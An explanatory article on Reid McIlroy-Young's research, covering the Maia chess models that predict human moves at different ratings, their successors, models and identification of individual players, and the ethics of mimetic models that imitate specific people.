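# Reid McIlroy-Young's work on Maia chess and aligning AI with human behavior

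## Who Reid McIlroy-Young is and what "alignment" means in this work

Reid McIlroy-Young is a computer scientist and one of the builders of Maia, a family of chess programs that predict the move a person would play instead of looking for the best one. He began the work as a PhD student at the University of Toronto. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which he wrote with Jon Kleinberg, Siddhartha Sen of Microsoft Research, and Ashton Anderson of Toronto, introduced Maia as a way to bring very strong AI closer to human behavior. "Alignment" in this work means matching what people do, whereas in AI research it more often means that a system does what people intend. The two meanings can differ because people do not always do what they intend.

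### Career

McIlroy-Young studied mathematical physics at the University of Waterloo. According to the University of Waterloo's *Reid McIlroy-Young*, a profile on the site of a lab where he once worked, a seminar with John McLevey drew him to computational social science, the study of social life through large datasets and software. They later wrote metaknowledge, a software package for quantitative research on science itself. He then took a master's degree in computational social science at the University of Chicago and started a PhD in computer science in Toronto, where he joined Anderson's lab. Some of his social science background shows in the Maia paper, which he and his coauthors filed under "empirical studies in collaborative and social computing".

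He is the first author of that paper and of the later papers on individual players. Others led the later chess work. Karim Hamade is first author and McIlroy-Young second on the 2024 paper about strong programs paired with weaker partners, according to the publication list in ML Anthology's *McIlroy-Young, Reid*. Zhenwei Tang and Difan Jiao are listed before him on the paper for Maia-2, the successor model from the same year.

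He moved from Toronto to Harvard. His GitHub profile describes a postdoctoral job at the School of Engineering and Applied Sciences (SEAS), "working on solving fairness problems with AI", and the SEAS directory lists him as an Associate in Computer Science.

McIlroy-Young's main paper from Harvard, *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024), is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, rather than chess. These models may change their answer to a multiple-choice question when the order of the options is reversed. That matters for fairness if someone uses a model to compare candidates and it slightly favors whichever comes first. McIlroy-Young, Olson, Katrina Brown, Linjun Zhang and Cynthia Dwork fixed this fault by changing how the model receives its input. A language model normally attaches a position number to each word or piece of a word. The team gave all the options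 the same run of position numbers and blocked the words of one option from influencing how the model processed the words of another. The model then has no information about which option came first, and they prove that the order cannot affect its output. The change usually affected accuracy no more than reordering the options does in an unmodified model.

### Ratings and chess engines

Chess players measure skill with a rating, a number that goes up after a win and down after a loss, with a bigger gain for beating a much stronger opponent. Maia's data come from Lichess, a free online chess site where people had played more than a billion games by 2020. Lichess calculates ratings with Glicko-2, a descendant of the Elo system. The average rating at that time was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. A player rated 1100 is therefore well below average, and one rated 1900 is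 close to the top 10%.

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves. Stockfish, the reigning computer champion in 2020, uses tree search. It considers the available moves, the opponent's replies, the answers to those replies and so on to some depth, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best outcome if the opponent plays well. At the time, it scored positions with rules that human experts had worked out, such as how much a knight is worth and where it is well placed.

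Leela is an open-source version of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random moves. One part of Leela's neural network, the policy network, gives a probability to each possible move in a position, and another part estimates who will win. Leela uses these outputs to decide which lines to explore in a tree search. The policy network can also choose moves without search, by playing the move with the highest probability. Maia works this way, with a network trained on human games.

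### Why model people when the machine is better?

Chess engines had definitively overtaken human players by 2005, yet growing numbers of people kept playing. McIlroy-Young and his co-authors expect software to overtake people in other fields too. In some, people will probably stop doing the work, as with solving large systems of equations. In others, they will keep working alongside the software because the transition takes a long time, regulations require human oversight of important decisions, or they like the work.

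Such people could learn a great deal from a system that surpasses them. But the system may reach its answers in a way no person would, which can make its advice hard to interpret, hard to learn from "or even dangerous for humans to follow", as McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg put it. Chess has a mild version of this danger. An engine may recommend a sacrifice that wins only if the player finds the next eight moves, and an average player who takes the advice will end up a piece down. In its introduction to Maia, Anderson's group, the Computational Social Science Lab, says more generally that engines recommend the moves they would play themselves, which are not always the moves an average person should play.

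McIlroy-Young and his coauthors propose to begin by modeling people's individual decisions. Matching people's overall success rate is too weak a goal. Suppose a doctor and a program each judge whether 100 patients have a disease, and each is right about 80 of them. They may be wrong about the same 20 patients. Or each may be wrong about a different 20, in which case they disagree about 40. In the second case, the program is as accurate as the doctor, but you learn little from it about how the doctor decides.

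Medicine, law, hiring and lending are the fields the paper has in view, but the question is hard to pose precisely there. So the authors looked for a model system, a simpler setting in which they could study it cleanly, and they set three requirements:

- AI must already be superhuman at the task. Otherwise the program's own limits would prevent it from covering the full range of human skill. Chess engines had met this condition for some fifteen years.
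- There must be a great many recorded decisions, each with its context. Online chess sites store the position a player faced, the move played and the time taken over it.
- The decisions must come from people of widely different ability. Chess players range from complete beginners to world champions, and ratings measure the differences accurately.

Chess also gives the researchers a simple way to define success. They give the program a position from a real game between two people and check whether it chooses the move the person played. The share of positions in which it does is the program's move-matching accuracy. This cannot reach 100% because, as Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* notes, the same person may play a different move on seeing the same position twice.

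### Does a weakened engine play like a weaker person?

People wanted human-like chess opponents long before Maia, and the usual method was to weaken a strong engine, which McIlroy-Young and his coauthors call attenuation. Stockfish is usually weakened by limiting how far ahead it may search, and Lichess offers eight computer opponents made this way. These opponents do lose to ordinary players. Many players felt that the weakened engines still did not play like people, but nobody seems to have measured this.

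The team built nine test sets, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900. Each set held 10,000 games between players in the same band. The researchers left out the fastest games, any move made with under 30 seconds left on the clock, and the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart. About 500,000 positions remained in each set. A good model of players at 1300 should match many of their moves, and it should match them better than it matches the moves of players at 1100 or 1900, since otherwise it has captured nothing particular to that level.

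Stockfish failed on both counts. The researchers ran it at every search depth from 1 to 15, and it matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. At every depth it predicted stronger players better than weaker ones. Even the version that looks only one move ahead, which plays badly, predicted players rated 1900 better than players rated 1100. Searching deeper did not steadily improve its predictions, since depth 5 did worse than both depth 1 and depth 15. Even for fairly weak players, one of the strongest versions predicted moves best.

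Leela looked more promising, because commentators had described AlphaZero's style as more human. It can also be weakened in a different way, by stopping its self-play training early and keeping the partly trained network. The team tested eight such versions. The strongest matched at most 46% of human moves, more than any version of Stockfish. But each version's accuracy changed little, if at all, with the players' ratings. One matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

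The best results for several versions show the pattern. The numbers after Leela's name are ratings on the Leela project's own scale and do not correspond to Lichess ratings.

| Engine version | Highest accuracy | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | 39.8% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
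| Leela 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela 2200 | 37.1% | 1100 |
| Leela 2700 | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 |

A very strong engine is a better guide to a weak player's moves than a weakened engine because weak players are also trying to find good moves, and in many positions the good move is obvious, such as taking back a piece that the opponent has just captured. A strong engine gets those right. It has no information about the positions where people go wrong, though, and a handicap does not supply it. An engine with a depth limit accounts for everything within that depth and nothing beyond it, whereas someone rated 1100 may miss a capture on the very next move and still know a plan that takes ten. A half-trained Leela has its own weaknesses, left over from games in which no human took part. Either engine can lose as often as a person does, but for quite different reasons. The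 lab describes weakened Stockfish as "regular Stockfish chess with a lot of noise mixed in".

The experiment tested only these two handicaps, and another way of weakening an engine might do better. But it shows that a program can play at a person's level without playing like that person. Maia passed 50% on the same test sets, so it was possible to predict more than 46% of moves.

### Two meanings of alignment

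In the Maia papers, a program is aligned with people to the extent that it makes the same decisions they do. Most writing on AI safety uses a different standard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a common definition, that an AI's goals, values and behavior should be consistent with what its creators or operators intend. It adds that researchers know little about what goals or values today's systems have, if any, so in practice much of the field uses a shorter version, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended."

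Both standards concern behavior, but they differ in what the behavior has to match. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) repeats Iason Gabriel's list of things one might align an AI with: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. The list does not include what people actually do. A person's behavior is evidence of what they want, but poor evidence when they are making a mistake.

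A player who intends to win may still leave the queen where the opponent can capture it for nothing. A program aligned with the player's behavior will predict this blunder, and will make it if playing in the player's place, whereas a program that serves the player's intention will warn the player before the move.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one conception on which an AI is aligned "if it does that which we want it to do". Maia's builders wanted it to imitate human players, so by that test it is behaving properly when it copies a human blunder such as giving away the queen. Matching human behavior and doing what we want are compatible as long as everyone involved wants a copy of human play, but they conflict when someone takes Maia's moves as advice.

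One objection to this kind of alignment is that if AI is better than people at a task, bringing it closer to them makes it worse and gives it their errors. The Maia team does not dispute the part about errors. According to the project's website, Maia Chess' *Human-AI Collaboration for Chess*, the program shows common human biases and makes many of the mistakes people make. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that McIlroy-Young co-wrote, contrasts the usual practice of having machines imitate experts with its own aim of learning "a flawed, human value function" from people who are not experts. Copying human flaws is harmless in chess, but a lending system that faithfully copied past decisions would also copy any prejudice in them.

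The reply is that prediction is groundwork, and nobody has to treat the predicted move as a recommendation. In the abstract of his 2021 talk *Maia Chess*, given at a Microsoft Research event, McIlroy-Young calls building agents that better understand human behavior "a first step" in aligning the behavior of AI agents with that of humans. He mentions people who want to learn from AI or collaborate with it, and people who will have to deal with AI agents acting independently. In the University of Toronto's *To err is not just human*, Anderson argued for using the model in teaching. He said existing engines point out every departure from perfect play but cannot tell a player which mistakes are worth working on. A program that can predict which errors are typical at a given level could identify the ones worth working on.

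I find no flaw in that for chess, but it depends on having a separate way to tell mistakes from good decisions.

In chess, Stockfish can distinguish good moves from bad ones. The team counted a move as a blunder if, by Stockfish's evaluation, it cut the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Banks and hospitals have no comparably reliable way to evaluate decisions, and a model of human decisions there would reproduce both good and bad judgment without showing which is which. The 2020 experiments measured only prediction and did not test whether players improve faster by studying with such a program than with Stockfish.

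## How Maia predicts the moves of players at different levels

The 2020 version of Maia consists of nine separate neural networks, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900. To predict a move, you pick the network for the player's level and take the move it gives the highest probability.

### Training on human games

Each network learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in its rating band, with four million games each from 2017, 2018 and 2019. That many games is enough for Leela to go from random moves to superhuman play.

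The network receives the current position and the 12 single moves that led to it, six by each side. It assigns a probability to each possible move, and the training program compares these probabilities with the move the person played. If the network gave that move a probability of p, the penalty is −log p, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for 1%. The program adjusts the network slightly to reduce the penalty, then repeats this with new positions, about 400 million in all.

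People at the same level often play different moves in the same position, so no network can eliminate the penalty. The average penalty is lowest when the probability the network gives each move equals the share of players who choose it. If 60% of players rated 1100 would castle in a position, the ideal network for that level gives castling a probability of 60%, whether or not castling is a good move. The network also learns to estimate who will win, but Maia does not use that estimate to choose a move.

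Unlike most chess programs, Maia does not search ahead from the most likely moves. When McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and their coauthors added a small search of ten steps, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Search favors moves that work out well, including some that a player at the level being predicted would never consider. Giving the network the previous moves raised accuracy by about 3 points, perhaps because recent moves show what a player is planning. Making the network much larger raised accuracy only a little more.

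### What the nine networks got right

The team tested Maia on the same positions as Stockfish and Leela.

| Maia version | Highest accuracy | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| 1300 | 51.8% | 1400 |
| 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| 1700 | 52.7% | 1800 |
| 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Each version of Maia best predicts the moves of players at or slightly above its own level, and it gets steadily worse for players further from that level. Maia's lowest score was 46%, when the 1900 version predicted players rated 1100. That equals the best score of any Leela version at any level.

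Maia's nine networks, each trained for a different rating level, often predict the same move. The 1100 and 1900 versions agree in 65% of positions, and neighboring levels agree more often. For players rated 1100, using the 1100 version instead of the 1900 version improves accuracy by at most about five percentage points. Much of Maia's advantage over Leela therefore comes from training on human games, and a smaller part from training on games at a particular level.

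Every program in the test predicted good moves more accurately than bad ones, but Maia was more accurate than Leela on both. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be taken, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time. In one of their examples, the nine networks predict that players will make a tempting but wrong pawn move until they reach a rating of about 1500.

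### Predicting blunders

The team also worked on the simpler task of predicting whether a player's next move in a given position would be a blunder. They tried Maia's networks, but a separate network they trained for this task did far better.

The network that predicts blunders learned from games that Lichess had already analyzed with Stockfish, so the team knew which moves were blunders. The test contained nine million blunders and nine million other moves, so guessing would be right half the time. Given only the board, the network was right 67.7% of the time. Adding the players' ratings, the time left on their clocks and Stockfish's score for the position raised this to 71.7%. The best simple baseline, which combines many decision trees, reached 63% with the same information. The comparison somewhat favors the network, because it learned from more than 450 million moves and the baseline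 from only three million.

Warnings based on the network would also be correct less than 71.7% of the time, since most moves in real games are not blunders. If 50 of every 1,000 moves are blunders, and the network classifies 71.7% of both blunders and other moves correctly, it will flag 36 blunders and 269 other moves. Only about one warning in eight will be correct.

Blunders were easier to predict for groups of players. For positions that appeared more than ten times, the team's best network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of the players had blundered. These positions come almost entirely from the beginning and end of the game, because positions in the middle rarely repeat.

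### Playing against Maia

Since February 2020, anyone on Lichess has been able to play against three of the networks: maia1 (the 1100 version), maia5 (1500) and maia9 (1900). Ashton Anderson (2026) writes in *Introducing Maia-3* that they have played millions of games. Their Lichess profiles show 8,332 days of playing time for maia1, 4,263 for maia5 and 6,305 for maia9. Each total is longer than the time since the bots appeared, so they must play many games at once.

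A bot that predicts the moves of players rated 1100 may not play like someone rated 1100. Suppose that in some position 60% of these players find the good move, and the other 40% divide equally among four different mistakes. A bot that always plays the most likely move will always play the good one here. Over a whole game, such a bot avoids all the mistakes that only a few players make, but it always falls into a trap that catches most of them.

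The bot could instead choose at random according to the probabilities. It would then err 40% of the time, as people do, but it would match their moves only 40% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 for the good move plus 0.1 × 0.1 for each of the four mistakes), compared with 60% if it always played the good move. So the method that makes the bot too strong scores higher on the accuracy test.

Anderson and McIlroy-Young gave much the same explanation when they introduced the bots. They wrote that playing Maia 1100 is like playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. They said every version played above its training level. The Lichess ratings support this for the two lower versions. Maia1 is rated 1459 in blitz (games with a few minutes per player), 1510 in rapid, which is slower, and 1605 in classical, which is slower still. Maia5 is rated 1662 in rapid. But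 maia9 is rated only 1686 in blitz, more than 200 points below the players it learned from, and an earlier snapshot shows 1644.

The networks for maia1 and maia9 were trained on games by players rated 800 points apart, yet the bots' blitz ratings differ by only 227 points. TobiasLogic's *ChessMamba v2* describes an even smaller difference, which the developer of a hobby chess engine found in games between Maia versions. The 1900 version was about 143 points stronger than the 1100 version, and the 1500 and 1700 versions were evenly matched. The developer attributes this to the lack of search. A player rated 1900 avoids many blunders by checking what the opponent can do next, whereas a network without search has to recognize the danger from the position alone. Averaging out mistakes helps the weaker versions more than the lack of search hurts them, but for the 1900 version the harm seems to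 be greater than the benefit.

Players' opinions were mixed in a thread on the Chess.com forum. A self-described beginner said Maia felt more human than the site's own bots, which followed opening theory for several moves and then played something senseless. Another player reported beating maia9 easily despite having a much lower rating.

### Maia-2: one model for all levels

The nine networks were trained separately, so nothing keeps their predictions consistent from one level to the next. The 1200 version may give the right move a high probability, the 1300 version a low one and the 1400 version a high one again. People rarely improve like that, and a teaching program that relied on these predictions would give odd advice about what to learn next.

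In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that receives both players' ratings. Its first stage turns the position into a set of features without using the ratings, and its second stage weights those features according to both ratings. The original Maia could not account for the opponent's rating and learned only from games between players in the same rating band. Maia-2 also learned from mismatched games, which the team oversampled because they are rare. It has about a quarter as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as the nine old networks combined, and it receives the current position but not the earlier moves.

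Maia-2 matched 53.3% of moves on average across three groups of players, against 51.4% for the best single version of Maia. That comparison favors Maia-2, because a single version of Maia has to predict players far from its own level. Using the best of the three tested versions for each group raises Maia's average to 52.4% and cuts the lead to less than a point. An outside test in *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) found a larger lead for Maia-2, 53.0% to 51.2% on the full 2020 test set, even though it used the version of Maia closest to each player's rating.

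The improvement in consistency is much clearer. Tang and colleagues counted the positions in which the predicted probability of the correct move rose at every step up in rating. This happened in 1% of positions with the original Maia and 27% with Maia-2. The standard is strict, since one small dip anywhere on the scale disqualifies a position. The team chose not to force the probability to rise with rating, because better players may do worse in some positions.

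In Maia-2, changing the opponent's rating changed the predicted move in at most 6% of positions, while changing the rating of the player to move changed it in up to 22%.

Tang and colleagues randomly assigned people who challenged their bots on Lichess to either the original Maia or Maia-2. People asked for a rematch after 41.2% of games with Maia-2 and 40.3% with the original, so Maia-2 was at least as engaging. Chessiverse, a company that offers computer opponents, later rebuilt its bots on Maia-2 after two and a half years of writing its own, as its developer explains in *Bots 4.0*.

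### Allie: search in proportion to thinking time

Neither Maia nor Maia-2 searches ahead, and both ignore how long people think. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) addressed both points with Allie, a program by a separate group based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University. Allie treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats text as a sequence of words. From the moves so far, it predicts the next move, how many seconds a person would take over it, and who will win. It also learned when people resign, and in the test games it resigned in 86% of the positions where the human player did and almost never elsewhere.

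Allie searches more when it predicts that a person would think longer. It runs 50 steps of search for the average position, 100 if it predicts that a person would think twice as long as average, and almost none for a move that people play at once.

This made little difference to move-matching accuracy, which rose from 55.7% to 55.9%. The gain came at ratings of 2300 and above. It made a much larger difference to playing strength. The team had several versions of Allie and the original Maia play 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess, and estimated each program's strength from its results. A program that adapts perfectly to its opponents would perform at 1100 against players rated 1100 and at 2500 against players rated 2500.

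| Program | Average gap from opponents' rating | Performance against 1100 | Performance against 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, version closest to the opponent | 146 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, same search for every move | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, search based on thinking time | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, Allie picks its moves at random according to their probabilities. It played close to the level of its weakest opponents, as the 60/40 example would suggest, but strong opponents beat it easily. The two versions with search searched the same amount on average, so the 210-point gain against the strongest players came from searching more in positions where people stop to think.

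Maia 1900, the version that faced the strongest players, also did much better in these games than its Lichess rating would suggest. Its performance rating was 2138, compared with 1686 on Lichess. The difference may come partly from the opponents. Its Lichess account, Maia9, has spent years playing anyone who challenges it, and some of those players may have learned which lines beat it.

Search made Maia's predictions worse in 2020, but it made Allie's slightly better. The two programs differ in too many ways to say exactly why, but the earlier result does not hold for every kind of search. Players still complained that Allie blundered late in the game and sometimes took a long time to move when only one move made sense.

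### Maia-3

Maia-3 appeared in May 2026, and *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the model. McIlroy-Young is not an author, and only Tang and Anderson from the Maia-2 team took part.

Maia-3 is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but its units are the 64 squares of the board instead of words. A transformer calculates how strongly each unit should affect every other unit, usually taking into account how far apart they are. Ordinary distance is a poor guide in chess, where a bishop can cross the board from corner to corner in one move. Maia-3 therefore uses the current position to calculate which squares are closely connected. The same design, trained to play well instead of like a human, raised Leela's rating by more than 100 points.

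The new model also brings back the history that Maia-2 had dropped. Tang and colleagues had considered its effect on human decisions small, but Monroe and colleagues found that adding the seven previous positions improved predictions substantially. Going back further did not help. (They describe the original Maia as having used no history, which contradicts the 2020 paper.)

They tested Maia-3 on the 884,049 blitz positions that Allie's developers had put together:

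| Model | Moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia, version closest to the player | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie without search | 55.7% |
| Allie with search based on thinking time | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

All of these percentages come from the same positions, so they can be compared with one another but not with the 52.9% from the 2020 paper. Maia-3 improved on Maia by 5.5 points, and nearly all of that gain came after Maia-2, which was only 0.4 points better than a well-chosen Maia. Maia and Maia-2 both did worse than a language model not designed for chess. Maia-3 covers ratings from 600 to 2600, a far wider range than the nine original networks covered.

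### Maia-3, Allie 2.0 and Chessbook-1

Allie's developers have since released a second version, which handles games at every speed. In October 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, compared it with Maia-3 and Chessbook-1, which Marcus built for the training site Chessbook. The test positions came from Lichess games played in September 2026, later than any of the three models' training data.

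On 28,000 blitz positions, excluding those where players were short of time, the three models predicted moves about equally well. Allie 2.0 matched 57.5% of players' moves and the other two matched 57.3%, a difference within the margin of error. Allie 2.0 has 5.6 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as Maia-3, but the extra size barely improved its accuracy here.

A second set of 30,000 positions covered games at every speed, including moves made in the last seconds on the clock. On this set, Allie 2.0 was about a point ahead of the other two models at most ratings, and Chessbook-1 did better than Maia-3 for players rated above 1800. Maia-3 was at a disadvantage because it was trained only on blitz moves made before time ran short.

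Marcus also graded the models on how well their playing strength matches a given rating. Chessbook-1 scored 81 out of 100, Maia-3 scored 56, and Allie 2.0 scored 48. Marcus built Chessbook-1 and designed the grading, so this ranking needs independent confirmation. The move prediction results are easier to trust because a competitor's model came first.

One of Marcus's examples shows why it is worth measuring strength separately from move-matching. Suppose a bot samples its moves from its predicted probabilities, which are excellent except that they always assign 5% to some bizarre blunder. The bot will do very well on a move-matching test, but it will give away a piece about twice in every 40-move game.

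## Modeling and identifying individual players

Maia predicts what players at a given level tend to do. But two people with the same rating can play quite differently, and a coach built for one of them would ideally know how that person plays. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2022), McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues set out to model individual players. They expected to fail because they doubted that one person's habits were distinctive enough for a personal model to do much better than a general one.

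### Fine-tuning Maia on one person

The team fine-tuned the 1900 version of Maia by continuing its training on the blitz games of a single Lichess player. They did this separately for 400 players, all with average ratings between 1000 and 2000 and at least 20,000 games. Each model took about 40 minutes to train on one graphics processor. The researchers had expected a player rated 1500 to need a model that started from Maia 1500, but the starting version made little difference.

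McIlroy-Young and his coauthors held back a tenth of each player's games for testing and skipped the first five moves by each side. On average, the personal models predicted a player's moves correctly 4 to 5 percentage points more often than the best general Maia for that player. Memorized positions cannot explain this, because the personal models were still ahead at the fifteenth move, by which point almost none of the test positions had appeared in training.

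The personal models also predicted moves of every quality more accurately than general Maia did, including blunders, which could be useful for teaching. If a personal model gives a blunder a much higher probability than general Maia does, the mistake is more typical of that player than of others. Since other players mostly avoid it, that player can probably learn to avoid it too.

The gain depends heavily on how much the person has played:

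| Games played (at least) | Median games used in training | Nearest general Maia | Personal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,176 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 2,432 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 5,081 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 7,587 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 30,000 | 10,292 | 52.0% | 56.7% |
| 40,000 | 13,116 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Fine-tuning on only about 1,000 games makes the predictions worse. The researchers suspect overfitting. Fine-tuning changes every layer of the network, and a small sample contains many moves that the player happened to make once and would not repeat. The network learns these moves and loses some of what it had learned about players in general.

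The break-even point probably lies between 1,200 and 2,400 training games. The figure usually given, 5,000, counts games played on the site, and the median player in that group supplied about 2,400 games for training.

Early attempts with grandmasters did not produce the same gains. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) modeled 16 leading players of the 20th century with a lighter method that adjusts only one short list of numbers per player, and accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%. McIlroy-Young's team suggests that the strongest players mostly choose near-optimal moves, which ordinary engines already predict well.

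### Recognizing a player from small differences

The 400 personal models can also identify players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues gave every model the same 100 games by an unnamed player and picked the model that predicted the most moves correctly. This method identified the right player 98% of the time with 100 games and 86% of the time with 10. When they excluded each side's first 15 moves, accuracy fell to 55% with 100 games and 11% with 10, still above the 0.25% expected from random guessing.

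A model that predicts only 55% of a player's moves can identify that player 98% of the time because its small advantage over other models adds up over many moves. If the player makes 4,000 moves in 100 games, and the right model predicts 55% of them while a wrong model predicts 50%, the right model will get about 2,200 moves right and the wrong one about 2,000. Chance typically shifts each total by only about 30. Over 10 games, the totals are 220 and 200, and chance shifts each by about 10, so a few of the 399 wrong models are likely to score higher than the right one.

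The team also proved a guarantee. Let n be the number of candidates, p a wrong model's accuracy (at least one half), and p(1 + ε) the right model's accuracy. The right model will score highest with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of moves is greater than

(24 / ε²) × (ln n + ln(1/δ)).

For 400 candidates, accuracies of 50% and 55%, and 90% certainty, the formula gives just under 20,000 moves, far more than the method needs in practice. It is more useful for showing what makes identification hard. Halving the right model's advantage quadruples the number of moves needed, while going from 400 candidates to 40,000 increases it by only a little over half. The proof assumes that the right model has the same advantage over every wrong model, but a larger pool is more likely to include someone with a very similar style.

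### Behavioral stylometry

Training a network for every candidate is slow, and it requires thousands of games from each. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, describe a faster way to do what they call behavioral stylometry, identifying a person from their decisions alone. They adapted a technique from speaker verification, in which a program checks whether a recording contains a particular person's voice. It works in four steps:

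1. A network turns each of the player's moves, given as the board before and after it, into a list of 320 numbers.
2. A transformer combines the moves of one game into a single list of 512 numbers, the game's vector.
3. The program averages the vectors of a player's games to get a vector for the player.
4. For an unknown player, it computes a vector in the same way and picks the known player whose vector points in the most similar direction.

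In each round of training, the program takes 20 games from each of 40 players. It adjusts the network so that each game's vector moves closer to the average vector of the same player's other games and further from the averages of the other 39 players. The team trained the network on 64 million games by 16,181 players. The program can add a new player without further training by averaging the vectors of some of their games.

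The main test had 2,844 candidate players, with 100 known games each. The program received 100 other games by one of them, with the first 15 moves removed, and had to identify the player. The team also built a simple baseline that records which moves a player makes in the first five turns it is given. These are moves 1 to 5 if it gets whole games, and moves 16 to 20 if the first 15 are removed.

| Players to identify | Part of the game | Candidates | Baseline | Transformer |
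|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | After move 15 | 2,844 | 24.4% | 86.0% |
| Amateurs | Whole game | 2,844 | 92.9% | 97.9% |
| Amateurs, larger pool | After move 15 | 41,184 | 8.5% | 54.0% |
| Top-ranked players | After move 15 | 2,157 | 3.9% | 30.8% |
| Top-ranked players | Whole game | 2,157 | 65.1% | 55.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the 98% figure, but a crude record of opening moves achieves 93% on the same task. The 86% achieved without the first 15 moves is more impressive, though traces of the opening remain because many of the pawns are still where it put them. A version trained only on moves from the fifteenth onward identified 39% of players in a pool of 232, compared with 99% for the main version. The main version probably infers a player's openings from later positions, so some of what looks like decision-making style is a person's choice of openings.

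Top-ranked players were much harder to identify, and the baseline beat the transformer on whole games. This may be partly because the transformer was trained only on amateur games. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation, that the styles of elite players largely overlap.

A model can recognize a player without being able to predict their next move. The transformer cannot produce moves, but with opening moves excluded, it identified 95% of the 400 players who had personal models, compared with 55% for the personal models themselves. Recognition threatens a person's anonymity, and prediction makes it possible to imitate them.

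One model can now both imitate individual players and identify them. In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025), Omi, Caccia and colleagues trained a shared network with 256 extra numbers for each of 47,864 players. It can play in any of their styles and identified players from 100 games with 94.4% accuracy.

### Anonymous accounts

Many active players have more than one account, and some use a second one to try out ideas in private. Anyone with this software could use public games alone to compare an anonymous account with known ones. A match would reveal what the player is preparing and when they are online. Alexandra Wood, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI unmasks anonymous chess players, posing privacy risks* (2022), said studies like this "shed light on a significant mode of privacy loss."

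Players can make themselves harder to identify by changing their openings. McIlroy-Young and colleagues split individual players' games as White into those that began with the king's pawn and those that began with the queen's pawn. On average, a player's two resulting vectors were as far apart as the vectors of different people. But players who use this defense have to give up half of their favorite openings on each account.

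The experiment probably overstates the risk of identification for a careful player. The known and unknown games came from the same account, whereas people may open a second account to play differently. The correct player was also always among the candidates, which someone investigating a real account often could not assume. The researchers chose chess partly because being identified from chess games does relatively little harm. They wanted to measure the risk before others applied similar methods to driving or cellphone location data.

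### Mimetic models

In *Mimetic Models* (2022), McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues consider what happens when such imitation spreads beyond chess. They define a mimetic model as an algorithm trained on data from a specific individual to predict and simulate what that person would do in new situations. Unlike a deepfake video, which usually shows a fixed performance, a mimetic model can respond to the person interacting with it.

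The paper distinguishes four roles. The target is the person the model imitates, the creator builds the model, the operator uses it, and the interactor interacts with it. One person may have several roles. If you practice against a model of your next opponent, you are both the operator and the interactor, and your opponent is the target.

People might use these models to prepare for meeting the target, to replace the target, or to copy themselves. Deception is an obvious danger in all of these uses, but most of the paper is about problems that remain when everyone knows a model is involved. Three of its cases show why these problems remain.

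Players already study their opponents' past games. A model of an opponent goes further because it also responds in positions the opponent has never faced, and you can take back a move and try another. You could also have Stockfish play against it to look for weaknesses. The paper leaves open whether this works better than ordinary study. Some caution seems warranted, because a model that predicts 57% of moves will get five in a row right only about 6% of the time, if its errors are independent. It might still reveal that an opponent handles endgames badly.

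If having a model of an opponent does help a player, the main problem is fairness, since one player's gain is the other's loss. Telling the opponent about the model does not fix this, because it does not give them one to use in return. Consent seems less of a problem here than elsewhere, because tournament players expect their rivals to study them.

A job candidate could rehearse with a model of the interviewer to learn which achievements to emphasize and how modest to be. This may help both sides if it leads the candidate to talk about relevant experience. But the candidate may also learn from the model that the interviewer loves baseball and went through a difficult divorce, and use both to seem likable. Normally you learn such things about people by letting them learn something about you, and you do not get dozens of attempts.

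If the candidate admits all this at the start, the interviewer can be on guard. But the interviewer never agreed to be the subject of the rehearsals, the candidate still knows about the divorce, and other applicants, who had no model, are still at a disadvantage. The training data may have been public, but that does not help much, because people do not agree to let strangers practice on them by posting something online.

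A tutoring company uses a model of its most popular tutor while the tutor is ill. Parents are just as happy with the model, so the company never brings the tutor back, and then replaces its other tutors with the same model. Automation usually replaces people whose work is interchangeable, but this model is valuable because it copies what made one person hard to replace.

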